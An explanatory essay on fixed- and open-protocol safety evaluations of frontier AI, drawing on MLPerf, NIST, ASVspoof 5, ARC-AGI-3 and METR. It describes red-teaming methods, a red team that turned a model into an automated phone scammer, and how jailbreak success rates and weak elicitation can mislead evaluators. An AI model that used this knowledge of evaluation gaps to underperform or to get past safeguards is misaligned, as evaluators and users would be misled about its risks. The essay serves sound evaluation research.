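# Fixed-protocol and open-protocol evaluation of frontier AI models

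## What fixed and open protocols are

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or help a person do it, or whether the protections around the model hold. Developers run these tests before releasing a frontier model (one near the limit of current capability), and government institutes and independent firms run their own. In a fixed-protocol evaluation, the designers set the model version, tasks, tools, budget and scoring in advance and keep them the same for every system they compare. In an open-protocol evaluation, testers may use any method to draw out the behaviour being tested, within stated limits on access and budget.

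Machine-learning benchmarks have long run fixed and open protocols as separate tracks. For example, MLPerf, an industry test of computing speed, has Closed and Open divisions. Safety evaluators also worry about misuse that nobody wrote a test for. It is not obvious which protocol helps more with this, or whether either helps.

### One test, run two ways

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a language model can break into web servers. (The example and its numbers are invented.) She sets up 50 small servers, plants a flaw in each and hides a file there that only an intruder could read. Under a fixed protocol, she writes one prompt, gives the model a command line, allows it one attempt per server of up to a million tokens (word fragments) and counts the files it retrieves. The model retrieves 12, and another developer's model retrieves 5 with the same prompt, tools and limits.

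She then tests the first model under an open protocol. She gives it to four security specialists for two weeks, with the same 50 servers and permission to use the model however they like. They rewrite the prompt, add a scanning tool, let the model keep notes between attempts and rerun it wherever it failed. This time the model retrieves 31 files.

The same model produced both the 12 and the 31, but the elicitation changed. Elicitation is the work of drawing a capability or behaviour out of a model, by prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. The 12 reflects under-elicitation, which means the result is below what the system can do because the test used too weak a method or too small a budget. Budget covers tokens, attempts, time, money and expert hours, so it includes the specialists' fortnight. Much of their work went into the harness, the software around a model during a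 test, including prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that the harness matters so much for long tasks because one that preserves the state of the work and retries failed actions can let a model finish a job that it never completes in a simpler one.

The server test is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do when evaluators help it perform at its best. If the developer has trained the model to refuse such work and put filters in front of it, a safeguard evaluation becomes relevant. It measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring stop a user from obtaining harmful help. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, places tests of maximal capability before the developer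 adds safety mitigations and tests of safeguards afterwards. Evaluators can run either kind of evaluation under a fixed or an open protocol.

Safeguard evaluators often report an attack success rate, which can mean the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal or the share of attacked scenarios in which at least one attempt does. For example, if testers try each of 100 harmful requests ten times, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed across 40 of the requests, the rate is 5% by attempt and 40% by request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates, despite the name, reflect goals met rather than attempts, and that papers often leave the exact definition ambiguous.

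Attacks can also be static or adaptive. An attacker writes a static attack before the test and does not change it in response to the system under test, but develops or adjusts an adaptive attack against that particular system. A fixed protocol can include an adaptive attack only if the designers fix the procedure for adapting, such as the algorithm and the number of steps, and let the attack text vary from model to model.

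The field already uses "open" and "closed" for things other than protocols. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, call a benchmark open when its test items are public and closed when they are secret. They also distinguish open-weights models, which organisers can run themselves, from closed-weights models, which organisers can reach only through the developer's service. Source code can be open or closed as well. OpenAI suggests an open-source harness for controlled comparisons of coding agents, which puts an "open" tool inside a fixed protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments, uses "open-ended" for questions with many acceptable answers. These uses are all separate from the difference between a fixed and an open protocol. A fixed protocol can use public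 or secret test items, and testers under an open protocol may be working on a closed-weights model.

### What each protocol reports

Let S(m, e, t) be the success rate of model m with elicitation method e on task t. In the server example, e consists of the prompt, the harness and the allowance of tokens and attempts, and t is one server. A fixed protocol reports S for one chosen method, e₀, and a chosen set of tasks, usually as an average over the set. An open protocol reports the maximum of S over the methods its testers tried within their budget. A score is hard to interpret without knowing e. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim with no account of elicitation as a claim about a testing configuration.

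Let S*(m, t) be the largest S(m, e, t) an attacker could obtain using any method e within their reach. If e₀ is one of those methods, S(m, e₀, t) cannot exceed S*(m, t), and the same is true of every method the specialists tried. Both protocols therefore give lower bounds on S*(m, t). The specialists showed that the model can break into at least 31 of the servers, and a fifth specialist or a third week might have raised the count to 36.

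*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says testers should aim to enhance a model as much as a motivated bad actor would, but concedes that some further improvement is always possible and that there is no clear boundary for how far testers should go. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) makes the required effort depend on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough if the concern is an unsophisticated attacker, while the most demanding standard adds tools, agent software and fine-tuning (further training on chosen data).

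The lower bound holds only under certain conditions, which people tend to leave out. Testers sometimes have advantages that attackers lack. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes evaluators who work with a version of the model that has had no safety training, and who may fine-tune it, while the public gets only monitored access. A score from that setup can exceed what an outside user could reach. OpenAI likewise warns that testing with too large a budget can overstate a risk.

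The other condition is that the score should not depend on luck. Specialists who try 200 prompts on the same 50 servers and report the best total have partly selected for luck. The remedy is to use held-out tasks, which are test items that the organisers keep from developers, and from those who design attacks or defences, until the measurement. The International Network's guide recommends splitting the items into a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. It lists tuning on the reported items among the most common and consequential mistakes. For the 50 servers, the split might be 3, 37 and 10. Fixed protocols also need held-out tasks, since a developer can train on items it has seen. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a programme that scores models on datasets their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches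 AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Only the fixed protocol supports a ranking of models. Both models were tested with the same e₀, so the difference between 12 and 5 is due to the models, apart from chance. If other specialists then spent two weeks on the second model and retrieved 20 files, the two open results would establish only that S*, averaged over the servers, is at least 62% for the first model and at least 40% for the second. The second model could still be the more dangerous one, because its testers may have been less inventive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists expertise, teamwork and a tester's mood among the human variables that make red-teaming exercises (tests in which people play the attacker) hard to compare.

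The fixed ranking applies only to e₀, though. A model's score on a prompt that suits it badly is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one. For controlled comparisons, OpenAI accepts either one shared harness or a fixed set of standard harnesses, which evaluators choose beforehand to get reasonable performance from every system.

Scoring two systems in the same way can also mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge overcounts successful attacks on one system and undercounts them on the other, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. Developers can also undermine a fixed protocol through private testing. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that providers on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, tested up to 27 private variants of a model and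 disclosed only the one that scored best. This is a search over m instead of e, and it inflates the result in much the same way.

### Freedom of method and freedom of target

The specialists could use any method they liked, but only on the 50 servers. Discussions of red teaming often fail to distinguish the freedom to choose methods from the freedom to choose targets, although an evaluator can grant either one alone.

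| | Target set in advance | Target left to the testers |
|---|---|---|
| **Method set in advance** | Every model attempts the same list of tasks with one prompt, one harness and one budget. | Testers use the ordinary chat window and a set number of messages, and report any harmful behaviour they come across. |
| **Method left to the testers** | Testers use any prompts, tools or training to make the model complete the listed tasks. | Testers look for any serious harm, by any means their access and budget allow. |

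An evaluation can miss a danger in two ways, which Barnett and Thiergart treat as failures of separate assumptions. The first is weak elicitation, where the dangerous task is on the list and S(m, e₀, t) is low, but another method would have made it high. The 19 servers that only the specialists broke into were misses of this kind. The second is leaving the dangerous task off the list. For example, tests on servers would not show that a criminal could use the same model to talk bank customers out of their passwords over the telephone. Letting testers choose the method e fixes only the first kind of miss, because they take the maximum over methods while the list of tasks stays the same.

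Some evaluations fall between the two. Evaluators seldom test the harmful act itself and use proxy tasks instead. Barnett and Thiergart note that failure on a proxy is reassuring only if success on it is necessary for the harmful act. A model that fails on all 50 planted flaws might still write a message that tricks an administrator into giving up a password. Testers free to choose their method would find this only if the test environment included an administrator.

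Novel misuse is harmful use by a method, or towards a goal, that the evaluation's designers did not include. An open protocol with a set list of targets can find new methods, but finding new goals requires testers who are free to look beyond the list. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) uses this to distinguish the work of Microsoft's red team from safety benchmarks, which measure harms that people already had in mind. The team noticed that newer models might be more persuasive than older chatbots and considered how a scammer could use that. They persuaded a model to accept a scamming objective, then connected it to speech recognition and a synthetic voice to create an automated telephone scammer. Once a team has found a new misuse, others can write a fixed test for it.

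Testing without a set list of targets has no natural denominator, so it produces examples rather than rates. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because nobody is trying to compare the numbers. The findings also depend on what the testers happen to think of. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, to be confident of having covered misuse, evaluators would have to find every route that malicious actors could find, which is difficult when the actor may be a state.

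### The arithmetic of search

An open protocol is a search, so its result depends heavily on how long it runs. If, for illustration, each attempt independently finds a harmful route with probability p, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.5%, that probability is 39% for 100 attempts and 99% for 1,000. A team that stops at 100 attempts will therefore find no harmful route about three times in five, on a model that an attacker making 1,000 attempts would almost certainly break.

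The same formula explains how a change in counting can look like a better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison of two jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's refusals) that had scored 89% and 31% against the same Llama 2 model. For the first jailbreak, the original researchers had picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request and counted a success if that one worked, while for the second they had taken a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

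Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour, and find that the risk often comes from the few queries where this probability is highest. An average of 0.5% could mean that every prompt works once in 200 tries, or that one prompt in 200 works every time. Rerunning a single prompt a thousand times would almost certainly expose the harmful behaviour in the first case, but would very probably miss it in the second.

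If all n attempts fail, the evaluator can bound the success rate per attempt, p, by setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives p of roughly 3/n. After 1,000 failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, and deployed models process billions of queries a day, as Jones and colleagues note. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *Safety by Measurement* that a test can confirm that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise judges current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

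The bound also covers only attempts of the same kind. The probability p is a success rate over the population of attempts that the testers sampled, so it depends on the attackers, their methods and their targets as well as on the model. An attacker who draws from a different population faces a different p, and the 1,000 failures are no evidence about it unless something connects the two. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, and with attackers who do not adapt, 86% of their misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that deployment may contain a rare kind of input that the test set lacked, and that a forecaster who sees only common inputs cannot predict scores on the rare ones if the two are only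 weakly related. A thousand failed attacks on the toughest of the 50 servers would be evidence that attacks like those seldom work there, but not evidence about the telephone calls to bank customers, which nobody tried.

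## Two-track rules in MLPerf and in speech technology tests

MLPerf Training measures how long a computer system takes to train a neural network to a set accuracy. In the first version of its image test, entrants trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, until it labelled 74.9% of the validation photographs correctly. Companies enter to show how fast their chips and software are, so the neural network is only the workload. In the notation S(m, e, t), m is the computer system, and e is the network and its training recipe. The closed division keeps e almost constant, while the open division lets each entrant choose it.

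### Why MLPerf needed two divisions

DAWNBench, launched in 2017, was the first multi-entrant competition to measure training time in this way. Entrants could change the network, the training procedure, the software and the hardware. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) says this flexibility left room for new techniques but made it hard to compare hardware and software platforms fairly. If one entrant finishes in half the time of another, its chips may be faster, or its engineers may have found a better training method. The same doubt arose about the two teams of specialists who each used a different model to attack servers.

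Some narrower tests timed only basic operations, and others counted how many examples a system processed per second without checking accuracy. Calculating with less precise numbers can raise that count, but the resulting loss of accuracy may appear only after tens of passes through the training data. MLPerf's designers wanted to compare systems fairly and to encourage new methods, so they wrote separate rules for each purpose.

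### The rules of each division

A closed entry must be equivalent to a reference implementation, which is working code that defines the network and how to train it. The entrant must use a mathematically identical network, set its initial values in the same way, and use the same optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network during training) and training schedule. The entrant must also process the data in the same way and train on it in the same order. The entrant may rewrite the code for a different software framework if the mathematics stays the same.

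The closed division also lets entrants adjust only a short list of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training starts. The list includes the batch size, because a large machine works efficiently only if it processes many examples at once. A larger batch also changes how the network learns. ResNet-50 needed about 64 passes through the data with batches of roughly 4,000 images, but could need more than 80 with batches of 16,000, which raised the computation by 30%. A single compulsory batch size would have favoured the machines it suited. Unlimited tuning would also have been unfair, because some entrants have the resources to try far more settings than others.

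MLPerf also allows hyperparameter borrowing. After submissions close, an entrant may adopt another entrant's settings and resubmit, as long as the hardware and software stay the same. Mattson and colleagues report that several entries in the first two rounds improved this way. Under-elicitation therefore occurred even in the stricter of the two divisions, among entrants who were trying to win. A fixed protocol for AI models could similarly make a prompt or harness that works well for one model available for every model before the final scores.

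The open division of MLPerf Training lets entrants change the network's architecture, the optimisation procedure and the data augmentation (altering training examples to add variety). They must use the same data set and quality metric as in the closed division, so they cannot choose an easier target.

MLPerf Inference, which measures how fast a trained model answers queries, has a closed division and an open division. Closed entrants must use a model equivalent to the reference model and may not retrain it. They may use lower numerical precision, but almost all entries must stay within 1% of the reference model's accuracy. For ResNet-50, this means at least 75.70%, compared with the reference model's 76.46%. Open entrants must keep the same task and data set, but they may use any model, retrain it and set their own quality target. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues,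 2019) explains that open entrants must document how they deviate from the closed rules, and that their entries are generally not directly comparable with closed entries or with one another.

The open division of MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark for devices that run on very little power, lets entrants change the training data as well as the model and the training scripts (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark*, 2021). Entrants can also ignore the accuracy threshold to show what they gain in speed or energy efficiency by giving up some accuracy. They must still use the same test set and document any deviations. Nobody changed the training data in the first round, in June 2021. An open track doesn't ensure that anyone tries the methods it permits, so an open-protocol safety test that finds few or no problems is not necessarily good news.

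In the *MLPerf Inference* results table, open entries have extra fields for the model used and the submitter's notes. MLCommons, the non-profit that runs MLPerf, also controls how companies talk about their results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares results to state any difference in division. A comparison between an open and a closed result must also identify every way the open one would fail to qualify as closed. MLCommons can require anyone who breaks these rules to take the material down within three business days, and can bar them from submitting results in future.

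A safety evaluator could adopt the comparison rule almost unchanged. Under it, a report giving both the 12 and the 31 from the hypothetical server test would have to list the rewritten prompt, the scanning tool, the notes kept between attempts and the repeated runs. Readers could then see how much help the model had needed, and would have less reason to compare the 31 with another model's 5.

### NIST brings back the fixed condition

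NIST has tested speaker recognition since 1996. A system receives a recording of a known person and must judge whether that person also speaks in a second recording. The tests have a fixed condition, in which every team trains its system on the same designated collection, and an open condition, in which a team may use any data it can get, public or private.

In 2019 NIST offered only the open condition. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants' feedback at the workshop after that round led NIST to bring back the fixed condition in 2021. The aim was to compare teams' algorithms without differences in data affecting the results. NIST made the fixed condition compulsory and kept the open one optional but strongly encouraged it.

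The two conditions could differ greatly in resources. The main telephone collection for the fixed condition held more than 600,000 segments from 6,867 speakers, and teams could not use speech models pretrained on other data. Under the open condition, a few teams used private collections, some with recordings of more than 200,000 speakers. Even so, Sadjadi and colleagues found only slight gains from the open condition.

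NIST used the same arrangement for its 2022 language recognition test, which covered 14 languages and language varieties, most of them African. In *The 2022 NIST Language Recognition Evaluation*, Lee, Greenberg and colleagues (2023) report that 7 of the 14 teams they analysed also entered the open condition, for which NIST allowed an extra week. Six of the seven did better in the open condition than in the fixed one.

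NIST makes the fixed condition compulsory, so every team that enters the open condition also has a fixed result on the same test recordings. The difference between its two scores estimates how much the extra data and models helped that team. An MLPerf entrant may choose the open division alone, and then nobody can tell how much its changes helped. The NIST comparison is available only for teams that chose to enter the open condition, and those were probably the ones with useful extra data.

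### Unseen attacks in ASVspoof 5

Criminals can use speech synthesis to imitate a voice and get past speaker recognition. ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for detectors of faked speech. Its fifth edition, held in 2024, called its two tasks "tracks" and its closed and open rules "conditions". The results below come from the task in which a detector scores how likely a recording is to be genuine.

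*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a challenge in which teams build detectors for fake speech. Each fake comes from an "attack", a particular system for synthesising or converting speech, sometimes with an extra filter designed to fool detectors. The training set contains fakes from 8 attacks, the development set from 8 others, and the evaluation set from a further 16. Under the closed condition, teams build their detectors from the challenge's own training and development data. Under the open condition, they may add outside recordings and speech models that others have trained on large collections, provided these do not overlap with the evaluation data. Both conditions use the same evaluation set.

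Five of these 16 attacks directly modify an attack from the development set, for example by adding a filter, and two more build on those five. A detector that has learned to recognise the original may detect the modified version more easily than an entirely new attack. During the first phase of the challenge, teams could submit up to four times a day and see their results on a subset of the evaluation set. They had only one attempt at the full set, but by then they might have tuned their detectors to part of it.

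The attackers, who were outside contributors, also adapted. They tested their fakes against stand-in detectors that the organisers had trained, and tuned their systems to fool them. They did not adjust the fakes to each team's finished detector, which was what the challenge ranked.

Wang and colleagues report an equal error rate for every detector. A stricter threshold makes a detector accept fewer fakes but reject more genuine speech. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine speech rejected. In 2024 the best closed entry reached 8.61% and the best open entry 2.59%. The organisers' two baseline detectors, which had worked well on earlier data sets, had rates above 29%.

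The two winners came from different teams, so part of that gap reflects skill. Teams that entered both conditions allow a better comparison.

| Team | Closed condition: rank and equal error rate | Open condition: rank and equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| T45 | 4th, 14.33% | 1st, 2.59% |
| T27 | 21st, 26.17% | 3rd, 3.42% |
| T13 | 5th, 14.75% | 6th, 4.50% |
| T47 | 2nd, 9.18% | 26th, 9.18% |

Team T27 came 21st in the closed condition and third in the open one. T47, second in the closed condition, entered the open one without a pre-trained speech model and scored exactly the same, while most of the leading open teams used such models. The closed ranking was a fair measure of who could build the best detector from the supplied data, but a poor guide to who could build the best one overall. Results in NIST's speaker recognition test, by contrast, had differed little between its two conditions,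 so the size of the gap is hard to predict without running both.

The top detectors in both conditions did much worse with a threshold set in advance, which the official ranking did not show. Wang and colleagues ranked entries by an error score, about 1.9 times the share of genuine speech rejected plus the share of fakes accepted. For the official ranking, the organisers calculated this score at the best possible threshold, which they could find only because they knew the right answers. They also calculated it at a threshold set in advance, which a bank using the detector would need. The best closed entry scored 0.24 in the official ranking and 0.996 at the preset threshold, while the best open entry scored 0.075 and 1.000.

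A detector that accepts every recording has a cost of 1. Each score was supposed to be the logarithm of how much more probable the recording is if the speech is genuine than if it is fake, and the preset threshold on that scale was about −0.64. The top teams had instead scaled their scores to lie between 0 and 1, so every recording scored above the threshold, and the winning detectors would have accepted every fake at that setting. Rescaling the scores could correct this, and some teams had calibrated theirs well. The third-placed closed entry, for example, had a cost of 0.298 at both thresholds. But the challenge only encouraged calibrated scores, and the ranking did not take calibration into account. The open condition gave teams more freedom of method but did not solve this problem, because teams in both conditions were ranked by the same measure.

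### What later detectors report

Reported error rates on the same data are far lower for newer detectors. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) give an equal error rate of 0.14% for their company's product, with 521 mistakes in 680,774 recordings. They also quote rates of 0.38% to 0.79% for four other commercial detectors from an academic-run leaderboard. The 2024 results are therefore an outdated guide to what detectors can do.

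These low rates are weaker evidence about unseen attacks than the 2024 rates. The evaluation recordings are now public, so a developer can train on them or use them to choose between versions of a product. Selvarajan and colleagues say that they did no fine-tuning for the benchmark, but this does not rule out that the model encountered the recordings or those 16 attacks in training. They also acknowledge that tests like theirs do not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector. The data set also covers only some of the ways fakes vary. The same paper cites a collection of faked speech from social media, in 14 languages, on which eleven academic detectors had equal error rates between 40% and 50%, compared with 50% for guessing.

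Researchers have also continued to work under the closed rules. Yin and Zhao (2026), in *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5*, report an equal error rate of 12.52% and a detection cost of 0.243, almost the same cost as the best closed entry of 2024. The match is probably misleading, because when they rebuilt AASIST, one of the official baseline detectors, they measured an equal error rate of 18.58%, while the organisers had measured 29.12%. Their set-up evidently differs from the official one in some important way, even though both follow the closed rules, so their results support comparisons within their own experiment and little else.

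### Held-out attacks and freedom of method do different jobs

In ASVspoof 5, the held-out attacks test how well a detector handles new fakes, and the closed and open conditions determine what participants may use to build it. These two design choices are independent. The organisers could have run both conditions with familiar attacks in the evaluation set, and the open entries might still have won, but the results would have revealed little about new fakes. They could also have run only the closed condition and still tested every detector on 16 attacks that it had not seen in training.

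A fixed protocol can therefore test how safety measures handle some attacks their developers have not seen. An evaluator can withhold a set of jailbreaks, fix everything else and compare how well several developers' filters stop them. This does not test for novel misuse, because the evaluator already knows the withheld attacks. The ASVspoof organisers had collected all 16 attacks themselves, so neither condition could include a kind of fake that none of their contributors had thought of.

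Fields also differ in who gets the freedom in an open track. MLPerf, NIST and ASVspoof give it to the entrants, who use it to improve the system under test. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the evaluators try to improve the model's performance, so their position is close to that of an MLPerf entrant. In a safeguard evaluation, an open protocol gives the freedom to the attackers. ASVspoof's open condition gives it to the defenders and leaves the attacks unchanged, so its results show how much a defence can improve with more resources, but not how many more weaknesses a freer attacker would find.

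### Incentives run the other way in safety tests

MLPerf can rely on its entrants to work hard at getting the best performance from their systems, because they want high scores and pay for the work themselves. A half-hearted attempt mostly harms the entrant. Between the first two rounds of MLPerf Training, six months apart, the best results for 16-chip systems became 1.3 times faster on average, even though the underlying hardware had not changed and several accuracy targets had gone up. Mattson and colleagues attribute part of the gain to rule changes but believe much of it came from better software.

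The rule-writers can therefore concentrate on preventing inflated scores. MLPerf Inference bans entrants from storing answers to repeated queries, because the test data are small enough for a large system to hold in full. It also bans them from exploiting the known random seed that the test uses to generate its traffic. Both tricks would speed up a system more in the test than for real customers.

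A developer whose model is tested for dangerous capabilities may gain from a low score. A high score could delay the model's release, or require the company to pay for stronger safeguards and explain itself to regulators. The developer can get a low score without cheating by using a plain prompt, allowing one attempt per task and stopping after two days. The result will be accurate for that method, but S(m, e₀, t) will be well below what an attacker could reach. Rules against cheating do not address this lack of effort.

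This is a particular problem when developers run the open track themselves. An outsider can check a fixed-protocol result by rerunning the test with the same prompt and tools, but it is much harder to check whether a team looking for new methods did its best.

NIST's arrangement would also work less well in a safety test if developers could choose whether to enter the open track. Speech teams enter the optional open condition because extra data may improve their results. In a capability evaluation, if the open-track testers also try the fixed method, the open result cannot be lower than the fixed one on the same tasks, apart from chance. A developer that wants a low score therefore has nothing to gain from the open track, and encouragement alone may not be enough to persuade it to enter.

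The incentives are only partly reversed. Many dangerous skills are also useful, and a company that advertises its model's ability to write software has a reason to show off skills that a hacker would value. If a model scored very well on a public programming test and very poorly on a hacking test, people would ask how hard the developer had tried on the second. A company may also fear the consequences of calling a model safe shortly before somebody misuses it. These pressures probably offset the attraction of a low score more for some companies and types of harm than for others. For instance, there is no large market for skill at making nerve agents, so a developer has little commercial reason to demonstrate it.

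ASVspoof offers a partial solution for safeguard evaluations, because one group supplied the attacks and another built the detectors. The detector teams had no control over the fake speech, so they had to build better detectors to lower their error rates. A company that tests its own filters employs both the attackers and the defenders. It can lower its attack success rate by improving the filters or by attacking them less vigorously, and the reported number may look the same either way.

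The main reply to the incentive argument is that independent testers can be rewarded for what they find. A tester who earns money or reputation from each confirmed weakness wants a high score, just as an MLPerf entrant does. Attack competitions with prizes already work this way. The reply holds only if the developer cannot penalise testers for reporting weaknesses, so it depends on who pays the testers and who controls their access to the model.

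The size of a reward also limits how far testers will search. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt costs a tester $20 and the first confirmed route to a serious harm earns $10,000. The search pays only if each attempt has more than a 0.2% chance of success. A route that works once in 10,000 attempts would cost about $200,000 to find, so a tester motivated only by the prize would give up on it. A criminal who expected to make $1 million from the same route would break even at a 0.002% chance, a hundred times lower. When nobody claims the prize, the developer learns something about the routes worth seeking for $10,000, but very little about the rarer ones that a richer attacker could afford to pursue.

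## ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizons under different harnesses

The harness is much of what evaluators fix or leave free when they test language models. Researchers have run two well-known capability measurements, ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizons, on the same model under more than one harness, and the results show how much that choice can matter. ARC-AGI-3 uses puzzle games, while METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, bases its time horizons on software tasks. Neither measures misuse, so a model with a high score may still be unwilling to help a criminal, and one with a low score may still be able to.

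### One model, two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test how well AI agents learn in unfamiliar surroundings. It is a set of turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid. The model receives each frame as text, along with the current level, but no instructions. It has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on whether the model finishes and how few actions it takes. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. People can solve every game, but many take more actions than they need. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

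ARC Prize now runs the same games, with the same scoring, under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model can remember only what it writes in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model's developer supply the memory. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue it.

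OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six settings for how much it reasons before acting. The scores are for the Semi-Private set, which is separate from the public demonstration games.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
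|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six and come from different settings. When the setting is the same, the harness adds about 36 points at max effort and 80 at low effort. The higher scores also cost less, so a larger budget can't explain the difference.

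Reasoning effort matters a great deal under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the other. OpenAI had found a likely reason in July, while investigating the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. This result agrees with ARC Prize's own results for Astra, but it is weaker evidence because OpenAI ran the comparison itself, on games that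 anyone can study.

### Which score to use

ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the like-for-like one because every developer's model faces the same interface. The 62.7% is therefore the right figure for comparing Astra with another company's model. ARC Prize also thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The 99.9% figure better shows what Astra can do in these games with the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI says it uses both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so many ordinary users already have them.

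OpenAI announced at the launch that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. This fairly describes the Provider Adapter results, where even the lowest-scoring setting leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher. Under the Standard harness, there are still 37 points to gain. A fixed harness that limits models' performance can therefore keep a benchmark useful for ranking them for longer.

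Critics objected to the conclusions people drew from the score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that the result relied on proprietary software that rival developers could not use, and that Astra's record scores came from heavy prompt optimisation. The first complaint is a good reason not to rank Astra's 99.9% against a rival's Standard score. The second applies less well to ARC-AGI-3, because the Provider Adapter changes how the model keeps its earlier work, and OpenAI did not devise those features for these games. ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI and pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

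News reports spread a simpler mistake more widely by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness, so the like-for-like gap is still very large. MLPerf's publicity rules would have required anyone making the first comparison to state how the two tests differed. ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labelled results for both harnesses, which should make the error easier to avoid.

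The Provider Adapter is far from an open protocol. It lets each developer choose how its model manages memory, but nobody spends two weeks looking for the best way to play. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no such help. That is a sensible reason to exclude them from a comparison with people, but an attacker would have no reason to give up the tools.

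### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. A four-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work alone for four hours, and the agent may finish or fail a four-hour task in minutes.

The method dates from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which used 170 tasks. People attempt the tasks and METR records how long the successful ones take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

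p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, for instance, the agent should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

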